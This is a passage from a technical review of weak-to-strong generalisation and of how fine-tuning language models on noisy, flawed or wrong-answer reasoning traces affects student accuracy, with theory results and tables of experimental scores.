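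In that flat case, the student keeps all of the teacher's error that lies in $V$ and drops the part perpendicular to it. If the student had scans of the handwritten essays, it could represent both of the teacher's biases. It would then reproduce the teacher's scores, with zero misfit and a squared error of 25. Whether an error counts as random or systematic therefore depends partly on what the student can detect.

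This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy less, since a larger model should be able to represent more of its teacher's errors. But Charikar and colleagues define a strong student as one whose features suit the task, as a speaker of several languages has useful categories for learning another. Their student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only a final layer on top of them. With suitable features, the truth may be easy to represent and the teacher's mistakes hard to represent. The linear classifiers in Burns and colleagues' appendix show the opposite case, where the student had all of the supervisor's features and improved very little.

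The assumption that the student can represent the truth is essential. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the better one taught the worse one, the disagreement between student and teacher was about equal to the accuracy the student lost. A large disagreement is therefore a good sign only if it comes from the teacher's errors.

The theorem's prediction was useful but not exact when its assumptions held only approximately. Charikar and colleagues trained a large chemistry model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using labels from each of eight much smaller models. The theorem caps the student's error at the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest cap also had the lowest true error, but its error was 1.07 and its cap was 0.90. All eight students exceeded their caps, which can happen because real training sets are finite and real features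 can't express the truth perfectly. Calculating the cap also requires the teacher's true error, so a developer would need some correct answers.

Language models are trained with cross-entropy, not squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, but with an unusual training objective. SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. This heavily penalises a student that gives little probability to answers the teacher often gives. The paper's guarantee applies to a student that minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which instead penalises it for favouring answers the teacher almost never gives. That student's loss on the true labels is lower than the teacher's by at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q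 \,\|\, p)$.

The set of ordinary classifiers built on fixed features isn't convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju had the student average the outputs of many such classifiers. This adds an error term to the guarantee, which shrinks as the number of classifiers grows. In their experiments, around 100 were enough for the gain to follow the misfit closely. Neither theorem covers the usual fine-tuning of a language model, which changes its features as well as its final layer.

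### Stopping before the errors arrive

A student that can represent all of its teacher's errors can still avoid most of them if it learns the truth faster than it learns the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens even in very simple models. Teacher and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The student is stronger because it has far more neurons. The teacher learns from correct labels as well as its size allows, so all its errors come from having too few neurons.

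Such a student learns different components of the teacher's function at different speeds. By time $t$ it has learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of component $i$, where $\psi_i$ is that component's learning speed. Suppose the truth has a speed of 1 and the teacher's errors have a speed of 0.01. At $t = 10$ the student has learned more than 99.99% of the truth and about 10% of the errors, so its squared error is about 1% of the teacher's. At $t = 1000$ it has learned practically all of both and is no better than the teacher.

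Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how large the improvement can be. If the true function consists of components with a single speed, a student that stops at the right time has an error on the order of the teacher's error squared. For a true function scaled to size 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001. They also proved that the student can't do better than the square. These results concern formulas that approximate the networks' errors. The formulas matched simulations closely, but the link between the formulas and these networks' actual errors is still an assumption.

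The improvement is smaller when the student learns some parts of the true function more slowly than others. In one of their examples, the student takes so long to learn a faint component that by then it has picked up some of the teacher's errors on the main one. As the number of input dimensions $d$ grows, the teacher's error shrinks in proportion to $1/d^3$. The best student's error shrinks in proportion to $1/d^5$, whereas squaring the teacher's error would give $1/d^6$. If the teacher was too small to learn the faint component, the student can't improve on the teacher by more than a constant factor, no matter when training stops. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress the errors that come from the teacher's random features but can't recover what the teacher was unable to represent.

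The theory reproduces the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed, but the students in these calculations start from zero and learn only from the teacher's labels. Pretraining can give a model parts of the truth that its teacher lacks, and it can change the order in which the model learns. In the random-feature networks, the truth is simple and the teacher's errors are complicated, so early stopping works. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, the error was simple too, and students learned it early.

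### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

A developer choosing among weak supervisors may do better with a less accurate one, as the essay example shows. Suppose a second teacher ignores handwriting but gives long essays 4 points too many and short ones 4 too few. Its squared error is 16, compared with the first teacher's 25. But the student inherits all of the second teacher's squared error and only 9 of the first's 25.

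*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students taught by combinations of supervisors. In its basic case, the student's squared error is the part of the truth the student can't represent plus the part of the supervisors' error that it can. In two examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's squared error is 3 if the supervisors' largest errors lie outside what it can represent, and 6 if they lie inside. In the second example, the student does worse than its supervisors because it learns most of their error and also misses the part of the truth it can't represent.

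In a simulation with artificially built supervisors, Li and Cai measured how well the supervisors' accuracy predicted their value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice.

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which supervisor to trust. Li and Cai prove this using an example with three independent coin tosses, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1. A supervisor predicts $2u + z + v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$. The truth is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or its negative.

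| | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training the student makes things worse in the first case and better in the second. The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student are the same in both, so the developer needs correct answers to tell the cases apart. The mushroom photographs posed the same problem, but here the developer has to decide whether to train the student at all.

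A developer may need only a modest number of correct answers to decide how to weight the supervisors. With ten supervisors, there are at most nine unknown quantities to estimate, however many features the student has. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of correct answers. A few hundred checked examples could therefore be enough to choose between supervisors, even when they are far too few to train the student. These guarantees cover students that learn by squared error and whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, so they do not apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. The checked examples must also include the kinds of question that the supervisors get wrong, and a random sample can miss the rare ones.

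## Where the error sits in a reasoning trace

A long reasoning trace that ends in a wrong answer can consist almost entirely of correct work, and SFT trains the student on all of it.

Suppose a trace adds up 50 expenses, one per step. At step 30 it adds 45 to a running total of 612 and writes 667 instead of 657. The remaining 20 steps add correctly, so the final total is 10 too high. An answer check rejects the trace, yet 49 of its 50 steps are valid given what precedes them. The loss for each step is computed given the earlier steps, including any mistakes, so those 49 steps train the student to add correctly and only step 30 trains it to add wrongly.

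If such slips are random, they can cancel across steps just as random answers cancel across whole questions. If every trace in a training set contained 50 additions and one slip, every conclusion would be wrong, but 98% of the additions would be right. The correct sum would be the most likely continuation at each step, so a student that decodes greedily could get all 50 right.

Now suppose another trace adds the same expenses but never carries a digit. For 657 + 38 it writes 685 instead of 695. If half of the 50 steps need a carry, 25 steps are wrong, all in the same way. A student trained on enough of these traces will learn to drop the carry. A systematic error can also affect just one step. If the overseer always adds the last expense twice, 49 of the 50 steps are again valid, but the student will learn to add it twice too.

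A trace in which almost no steps are correct, like the lemonade trace with its square roots and cube roots, gives the student little to learn from. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of completely flawed traces rose from 25% to 100%.

### How small slips add up

A low error rate per step can still ruin most conclusions. If each of $T$ steps goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the trace never recovers from a slip, the conclusion is wrong with probability

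$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

A teacher that makes an error on 2% of steps reaches a wrong conclusion in 64% of 50-step traces. A student that copies the teacher's frequencies does equally badly. If greedy decoding lowers the student's error rate to 0.1% of steps, the student reaches a wrong conclusion in 5% of traces.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proved a general result of this kind. Their student learns single steps and then has to chain $T$ of them together. Its loss on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of its losses on the individual steps, and the constant doesn't depend on $T$. They proved this by considering the student's first mistake. Until then, its trace matches the correct one, so the mistake happens on the kind of input already covered by the single-step losses. They also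 proved that the final loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, using a task in which every error is permanent and the formula above applies.

### Errors that stay in one place

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked solutions to maths problems. In up to half of the solutions, they deleted one random step or changed its numerical result. They left the later steps unchanged, so those steps did not build on the wrong number. With half the solutions damaged, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 79.2% to 75.7%, and Llama2-7B's from 39.1% to 37.7%. Only Qwen's drop was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Leaving out the reasoning steps altogether lowered accuracy much further, to 19% and 8%.

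*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) reported an early experiment with far heavier damage. It fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 traces written by a computer program. The tasks were addition and subtraction with up to ten digits, multiplication and division with up to five, and finding the median of up to ten numbers. Each trace listed the values of the program's variables as it ran. For 5 + 6, for example, the trace recorded the two digits, their sum of 11 and a carry of 1. Training on clean traces raised accuracy from 40% to 91% on multiplication and from 31% to 97% on medians.

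Havrilla and Iyer used the term "static" for noise they added after the program had finished computing the trace. They changed digits at random or deleted lines, but left the problem intact. On addition, the model's accuracy remained perfect with 70% of the digits changed in every trace, and the model failed only when they changed 90%. If a change always produces a different digit, 90% is exactly the limit for symmetric noise with ten possible answers.

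The harder tasks were more sensitive to noise. With heavy noise, accuracy on medians fell to about half, mostly because of errors on lists with an even number of entries, where the last step averages the two middle numbers. The model could still pick out a middle number, but it had not learned to divide by two reliably.

Cancelling errors in this way takes many examples. When Havrilla and Iyer put six addition traces in GPT-4's prompt instead of fine-tuning, its accuracy fell steadily as the share of noisy traces rose.

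### Errors that spread

Havrilla and Iyer also tested what they called dynamic noise, which spreads to later steps. Whenever the program created a new number, it changed that number's digits with a set probability and kept computing with the result. This noise could affect any trace in the training set. When the probability was above 0.5, accuracy collapsed on all the tasks. On the median task, once the probability exceeded 0.3, the model could no longer reliably divide by two or tell when it should.

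This seems to contradict the example of the 50 expenses, where one slip makes every later total wrong but leaves the other 49 steps valid. One difference is that the noisy traces contained many slips. If a trace creates 20 numbers and each has a 50% chance of changing, about ten will be wrong. But the model had tolerated static noise that made 70% of digits wrong, so the number of errors can't be the whole explanation.

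Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model predicting the next number can draw on several earlier steps, so it can ignore one that is wrong. Some of those steps are still correct with static noise, but with dynamic noise everything after an error may depend on it, which leaves few correct steps to use. They didn't directly test whether this happens inside the model. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the expenses trace should cause trouble, because each addition needs only the previous total and the next expense.

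The traces also hide some of the work, which probably matters. A multiplication trace, for example, gives the results of additions without showing how the program did them. If the noise also changes numbers inside a hidden calculation, the visible result no longer follows from anything the student can see. With three hidden numbers, each changed with probability 0.5, the visible result would be computed from unchanged numbers only one time in eight.

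The noise can also change which steps the program takes, so the student was trained on wrong operations as well as wrong numbers. For example, a program that repeats an operation until it runs out of digits will repeat it too often if an error makes the number longer, and Havrilla and Iyer report that noisy traces could be much longer than clean ones. *Training LLMs with Noisy Algorithmic Chain of Thought*, a workshop paper by Havrilla on the same kind of traces, describes static noise as changing a trace's content but not its form, and dynamic noise as changing both.

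The expenses trace has one visible error, and every later step is the one a correct trace would take. Havrilla and Iyer's experiment didn't isolate that case, so it doesn't show that a single spreading error does much harm. Their advice to filter out traces with large amounts of spreading noise is sensible for traces like the ones they studied, but an answer check alone can't identify the traces with that much noise.

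### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran similar tests on a much larger pretrained student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that often checks its work and goes back to try another approach. The student's average accuracy across four sets of maths problems (MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench) was 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on correct traces.

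When trained on the same number of traces, all ending in wrong answers, the student averaged 63.1% and still got about two thirds of the improvement. Most of the 3.2-point shortfall came from AIME, where accuracy fell from 40% to 30%. That is a drop of only three problems out of 30, so the true effect of the wrong answers could easily be larger or smaller.

Li and colleagues also made damaged versions of the correct traces by replacing digits with random ones, shuffling the steps, deleting steps, or replacing steps with ones from other problems, which they called insertion. The table gives the average accuracy after training on each version.

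| Damage to the traces | Light | Heavy | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits (20%, 70%, 100%) | 64.5% | 62.0% | 2.7% |
| Shuffled steps (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted steps (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Inserted steps (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Removing every sentence with a word such as "wait" or "but" left the average at 63.0%, so the student didn't need those words to learn to reconsider its work.

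In Li and colleagues' experiment, coherent reasoning helped the student model more than correct conclusions did. A student trained on coherent traces with wrong answers improved by more than six points, whereas one trained on fully shuffled traces did no better than before training. The shuffled traces all had correct conclusions, and each step made sense on its own. Li and colleagues shuffled only the part where the model works on the problem and left the final write-up of the solution unchanged.

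The student trained on shuffled traces averaged about 18,000 tokens per answer on AIME problems, compared with 13,000 after training on the original traces. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider, and it referred to calculations it hadn't done. After training on inserted steps, the student might announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". It had learned to write steps that look like reasoning but don't follow from one another. Deleting steps also shortened the student's answers. With all the steps deleted, AIME answers averaged 620 tokens, and Li and colleagues note that this could account for some of the lost accuracy.

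Li and colleagues stated their conclusion in their subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Replacing 70% of the digits did less harm than disturbing 67% of the steps, which supports this conclusion. But it does not hold when every digit is random. Those traces kept their wording, step order and all their backtracking, yet the student's accuracy fell to 2.7%, far below its accuracy before training.

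How often the correct continuation appears may explain the difference. When 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are unchanged and a tenth of the random ones happen to be right. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. When all the digits are random, the correct digit is no more common than any other. Likewise, when all the steps are shuffled, the correct next step is no more likely to appear next than any other remaining step. On this view, students tolerate damage to structure or content as long as the correct continuation remains clearly the most common.

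The collapse might also have a simpler cause. Li and colleagues say they left the final write-up unchanged when they edited steps, but they don't say whether they did the same when they edited digits. If they randomised the final answers too, the student may have learned to give random answers. Even then, the result would limit the slogan, because the student's performance collapsed although the structure was intact.

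### Early and late errors

The experiments described so far corrupted the whole trace or random parts of it. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead chose which step to corrupt. They trained a two-layer model from scratch on made-up facts that work like "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is in Europe", and on two-step traces that combined such facts, going from Paris to France and then to Europe. To add an error, they replaced one of the last two names in a trace with a random one.

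The table gives the model's accuracy on new questions that combined relations in familiar ways and on questions with combinations it had never seen.

| Traces with an error | Error in second step: familiar / unseen | Error in first step: familiar / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.0% / 97.8% | 53.3% / 51.3% |
| 20% | 95.1% / 77.6% | 10.6% / 7.5% |
| 40% | 86.6% / 49.1% | 1.8% / 0.3% |

Errors in the first step were far more harmful than later errors. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports the same pattern from a mathematical analysis and a simulation, in which errors in earlier steps disturbed the final prediction but noise in the final label made almost no difference.

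However, the comparison by Yao and colleagues varies the number of invalid steps as well as the position of the error. If the trace goes from Paris to Brazil and then to Europe, both steps are invalid, because Brazil isn't in Europe, whereas an error in the second step makes only that step invalid. When Yao and colleagues made both names random in 20% of traces, accuracy was 11.5% on familiar combinations and 8.4% on unseen ones, about the same as with an error in the first name only. This fits the idea that the break between the steps is what lowers accuracy. They didn't test a slip like the one in the expenses trace, which would go from Paris to Brazil and then to South America.

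It is still surprising that a 20% error rate did so much harm, since the correct name was much more common than any wrong one. Memorisation explains part of the harm. Yao and colleagues traced one of the model's mistakes to a single noisy trace that began with the same name and relation, from which the model had learned the wrong next name. But accuracy fell just as far on the unseen combinations, whose facts had not been used to build the noisy traces, so the errors must also have disrupted the model's general ability to chain facts together.

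An early error does less harm if the information it destroys is available elsewhere. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. They scrambled the opening sentences of each trace into a meaningless block of words and numbers but left the rest intact. The table gives accuracy on problems with 15 operations and on harder ones with 20.

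| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| First 50% scrambled | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| First 75% scrambled | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| No trace, answer only | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The first sentence of a trace often copies a number from the problem, and later sentences repeat the number when they use it. This may be why scrambling the first tenth didn't hurt performance. As the scrambled part grows, the models have to do more of the calculation without writing it down. With 75% scrambled, they usually failed to finish their answers to the harder problems.

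The models also learned to write the scrambled block themselves, so none of their traces passed a step-by-step check, though they kept much of their ability to reach the right answer. Even a model trained only on valid traces gave an invalid trace with 32% of its correct answers on problems with 23 operations. A check of only the final answer would have accepted all of these traces as demonstrations for training another model.

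The effect of position is different when the error occurs while a trained model is solving a problem. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to GSM8K problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by about 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. After an early error, the model still has some steps left to recover. In training, the same late error affects only a few tokens, and the student can still learn from all the earlier steps.

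A developer might try to teach this kind of recovery directly. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes traces that contain a wrong addition, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and then the correct addition. The training left the wrong step out of the loss so that the student would learn the correction but not the error. As the title indicates, the method didn't teach models to correct themselves.

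## Fine-tuning on traces that end in the wrong answer

Researchers planted most of the errors in those experiments. Models also make errors on their own, and developers who train on model-written solutions normally discard the wrong ones. Several groups have instead trained student models only on the wrong traces.

Their results need two other scores for comparison: the student's accuracy before training and its accuracy after training on correct traces. The share of the gain that wrong traces keep is then

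$$\frac{\text{wrong-trace score} - \text{untrained score}}{\text{correct-trace score} - \text{untrained score}}.$$

By this measure, Li and colleagues' student model kept about two thirds of the gain. The share exceeds 100% if wrong traces work better than correct ones, and is negative if wrong traces leave the student worse than before fine-tuning.

### Wrong answers to logic puzzles

In an early test, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on answers to knights-and-knaves puzzles, with no reasoning included (*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*). Each character in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. For example, if Ann says that she and Bob are both knaves, she can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight.

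The models trained on up to 1,000 puzzles of a given size. In some runs, Xie and colleagues made every answer wrong by switching the roles of a random number of characters, at least one. Training on these answers still improved Llama3-8B's performance on new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, did not improve when it trained on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, and it got worse at smaller puzzles. It improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

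Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama learned from the characters whose roles were still right. But if the number of switched characters is equally likely to be anything from one to five, then on average three of the five roles are wrong. The most common answer has all five roles switched and appears 20% of the time, while no other answer appears more than 4% of the time. A model that learned this pattern well would get every role wrong. This may be why the more capable model did worse, but it doesn't explain Llama's improvement. When only half of the answers are wrong, the truth appears 50% of the time and its opposite 10%, so a model should be able to learn the truth, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did.

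Xie and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the right answers but replacing one step in every trace with a step from another puzzle. GPT-4o-mini still improved, but more slowly than with clean traces, and it ended up less accurate. Shuffling the steps did more harm than replacing one.

### Correct and wrong traces from the same teacher

The wrong trace about Chelsea's sugar comes from Chandra and colleagues, who compared wrong traces with correct ones from the same teacher. Gemma 2 27B wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and they kept one correct and one wrong trace where both existed. For MATH, which consists of competition problems, this gave 5,809 correct and 6,076 wrong traces, which they compared with 7,500 human-written solutions. The teacher made few mistakes on the easier GSM8K problems, so each training set had only 594 solutions. For Countdown, a number game, each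 set had 7,131 traces and there were no human solutions.

The students were small pretrained models that were fine-tuned for ten passes and answered the test problems with greedy decoding. The table gives the best accuracy each student reached during training. The column for four examples gives a student's accuracy before fine-tuning, with four solved problems in its prompt.

| Test and student | Untrained | Four examples | Human solutions | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
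|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 35% | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 9% | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% | 67% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |
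| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 9% | – | 34% | 18% |

On MATH, wrong traces raised Gemma's accuracy from 12% to 19%, a gain of 7 points compared with 11 from correct traces. The test had 500 problems, so the two-point difference between wrong traces and human solutions is only about ten problems, although Chandra and colleagues report that significance tests support their findings. Choosing the best score in a run also favors student models whose accuracy fluctuates. Llama's best score was one point higher with wrong traces than with correct ones, but its average score was 15% with wrong traces, 18% with correct traces and 17% with human solutions.

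Chandra and colleagues emphasise that training on wrong traces beat training on correct human solutions. But on MATH, training on thousands of human solutions helped Gemma and Llama no more than four examples in the prompt did, so human solutions were a weak baseline for these students. Comparing wrong traces with correct traces from the same teacher is a better way to measure how much a wrong conclusion hurts performance.

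Fine-tuning Gemma on wrong traces instead of correct ones did not measurably lower its GSM8K score. Both kinds of trace roughly quadrupled the untrained model's score, and the small advantage of wrong traces could be due to chance. The wrong traces also probably dealt with harder problems on average, because they came from problems that the teacher sometimes failed, while the correct traces were a random sample.

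Qwen started at 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K, and no training set changed its scores by more than a few points. If a model gains little from correct traces, its results can't show how much of that gain would remain with wrong ones.

A model can also learn from its own wrong traces. Gemma-2-2B reached 15% on MATH after training on its own wrong traces and 19% after training on its own correct ones. The larger Gemma-2-9B scored 30% with human solutions, 32% with the 27B teacher's wrong traces and 34% with its correct ones. On Python programming tasks, with 354 training examples, wrong programs again did better than human ones and worse than correct ones for all three students. Gemma-2-2B scored 22% with human programs, 26% with wrong ones and 29% with correct ones. Chandra and colleagues give no untrained scores for the 9B model or for the programming tasks, so the share of the gain is unknown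 in those cases.

### Where the wrong answer costs more

In Countdown, the player must combine three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One problem asks for 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. The teacher's correct trace subtracts 50 from 86, adds 63 and subtracts 42. Its wrong trace includes the step 63 − 6 = 57 but doesn't find a way to make the 6. It then stops searching and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31.

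On this task, Gemma scored 16% after training on wrong traces and 36% after training on correct ones, so the wrong traces produced less than half of the gain. Even that share probably looks larger than it should because the untrained score was zero. Chandra and colleagues kept only wrong answers that followed the rules of the game, so the traces taught the students what an answer should look like. With four examples in the prompt, the untrained Llama scored 16%. It scored 21% after training on 7,131 wrong traces and 38% after training on correct ones.

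The nature of the task may explain this. A wrong solution to a word problem can still have a sound plan and several valid steps before the error, and a student model can learn from all of them. A Countdown problem consists almost entirely of finding the right combination, which no wrong trace contains. The arithmetic in these traces is correct, but training on them also gives the student thousands of examples of searches that stop before reaching the target.

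### From careless traces to deliberately flawed ones

Chandra and colleagues also tested how much bad reasoning the training data can contain before it harms the student. They prompted the teacher to write completely flawed solutions to the MATH training problems, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. The trace that took square and cube roots to count lemons came from the same kind of prompt. The researchers then mixed the flawed solutions with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

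| Training set | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| All correct traces | 23% |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18% |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14% |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12% |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8% |
| Ordinary wrong traces only | 19% |
| No training | 12% |

Accuracy fell with each increase in the share of flawed traces. When three quarters were flawed, training didn't improve the student's accuracy, and when all were flawed, the student solved about 40 of the 500 test problems, down from 60 before training. Part of the decline could come from having fewer correct traces, since flawed ones replaced them. But a shortage of correct traces can't push a student below its untrained score, so the flawed traces must have taught it something harmful.

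An answer check would reject every trace in both the last flawed set and the set of ordinary wrong traces. The student trained on the flawed set scored 8% on the test, while the one trained on ordinary wrong traces scored 19%, about the same as a student trained on a set in which three quarters of the traces were correct.

The flawed traces in this mixture all make up formulas, and a student can learn that habit even when the individual mistakes look random. The theory of random error might suggest that students should cope better with the mixture. The made-up formulas presumably differ from one problem to the next, so no particular formula should become more common than the right method.

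### A larger test with four students

*Shape of Thought* used at most a few thousand wrong traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used many more. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition-style maths problems, producing 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong traces. They trained four student models on each set of traces for three passes. They averaged the maths scores over five sets of problems, and the other scores over tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming.

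| Student | Maths: untrained | Maths: correct | Maths: wrong | Other: untrained | Other: correct | Other: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 23.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 31.3% |

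Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second loss, which gives less weight to surprising tokens. Averaged across all students and both losses, training on wrong traces produced 94.7% of the maths gain from correct traces. Llama got only 79% of the gain with the standard loss, while Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with wrong traces than with correct ones.

The result held with a different teacher and a different subject. With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% in maths after training on correct traces and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. With much longer traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%. Traces about science questions also improved the students' maths, by nearly the same amount whether the answers were right or wrong.

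*Shape of Thought* used greedy decoding for its students, which can hide errors that a student has learned. Greedy decoding can't explain Yu and colleagues' results, because they sampled 16 answers to each maths problem at temperature 1.

They also tested the students on the training problems, where copying should be easiest. A student that reproduced the conclusions in its wrong traces would get all of these problems wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones, even though it had seen an average of almost nine wrong traces per problem, three times each.

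The student could still have copied some of the teacher's wrong answers without this showing in an average over 3,000 problems. On many of these problems, the teacher's wrong answers probably varied, so none appeared often enough for the student to learn it instead of the right one. On others, the teacher may have made the same mistake nearly every time, and the student may have learned it. Testing this would require looking separately at the problems on which the wrong answers agreed. That comparison would matter most to a developer whose overseer makes systematic errors.

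Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct. In one example, the problem is to multiply 8/4 by 12/8 by 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. The wrong trace explains the cancellation correctly but starts counting the terms at 2 instead of 1, which gives 503/2. Yu and colleagues say their conclusion applies most directly to local mistakes like this, and less to reasoning that has broken down completely.

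The fewer correct traces there were, the more it helped to add wrong ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% in maths after training on 512 correct traces. Adding five wrong traces for every correct one raised this to 26.4%, almost the same as the 26.5% it reached with all 22,222 correct traces. Training made 15 passes over the small sets and three over the large one, so the similar scores don't mean that 3,000 mixed traces are generally as good as 22,000 correct ones.

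### When wrong traces appear to do better

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising result. The researchers collected traces from Qwen3-8B on a large collection of maths problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to medicine. They had 3,660 wrong traces for maths and 8,697 for MMLU, and built balanced training sets of correct and wrong traces. They trained five student models on each set and tested them on maths and general reasoning. The general reasoning tests were MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and a set of varied puzzles called BBH.

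Each cell gives the student's score when untrained, after correct traces and after wrong traces, in that order.

| Student | Maths traces, maths tests | Maths traces, general tests | MMLU traces, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 / 38.6 / 37.2 | 24.1 / 41.5 / 52.4 | 24.1 / 54.4 / 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 / 53.5 / 53.5 | 44.5 / 51.4 / 66.2 | 44.5 / 65.0 / 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3 / 68.2 / 63.8 | 53.2 / 65.9 / 75.8 | 53.2 / 75.2 / 71.0 |
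| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.7 / 72.0 / 74.1 | 55.6 / 71.3 / 81.2 | 55.6 / 77.4 / 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 / 19.7 / 20.5 | 23.1 / 36.7 / 51.1 | 23.1 / 50.0 / 52.2 |

Students trained on wrong maths traces scored about the same on maths as those trained on correct ones. The largest differences, for the 14B and 32B students, went in opposite directions and came mostly from one 40-problem test that counts for a quarter of the average. On general reasoning, however, the students trained on wrong maths traces scored 10 to 15 points higher in all five cases.

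Tian and colleagues conclude that wrong traces help student models generalise out-of-domain, and they attribute this to the traces' more varied reasoning. Yu and colleagues had found no such advantage. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths traces and tested it on MMLU-Pro, so their results can be compared, although the untrained model's scores differ because the teams ran the test differently.

| Study | Untrained | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
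|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 38.2% | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | 26.6% | 32.7% | 53.7% |

The students trained on wrong traces reached similar scores in the two studies, so the question is why correct traces helped so little in the second study, where the score after them was only 32.7%. Llama is a more extreme case because both kinds of training lowered its MMLU score, from 66.5% to 42.0% after correct maths traces and to 62.1% after wrong ones.

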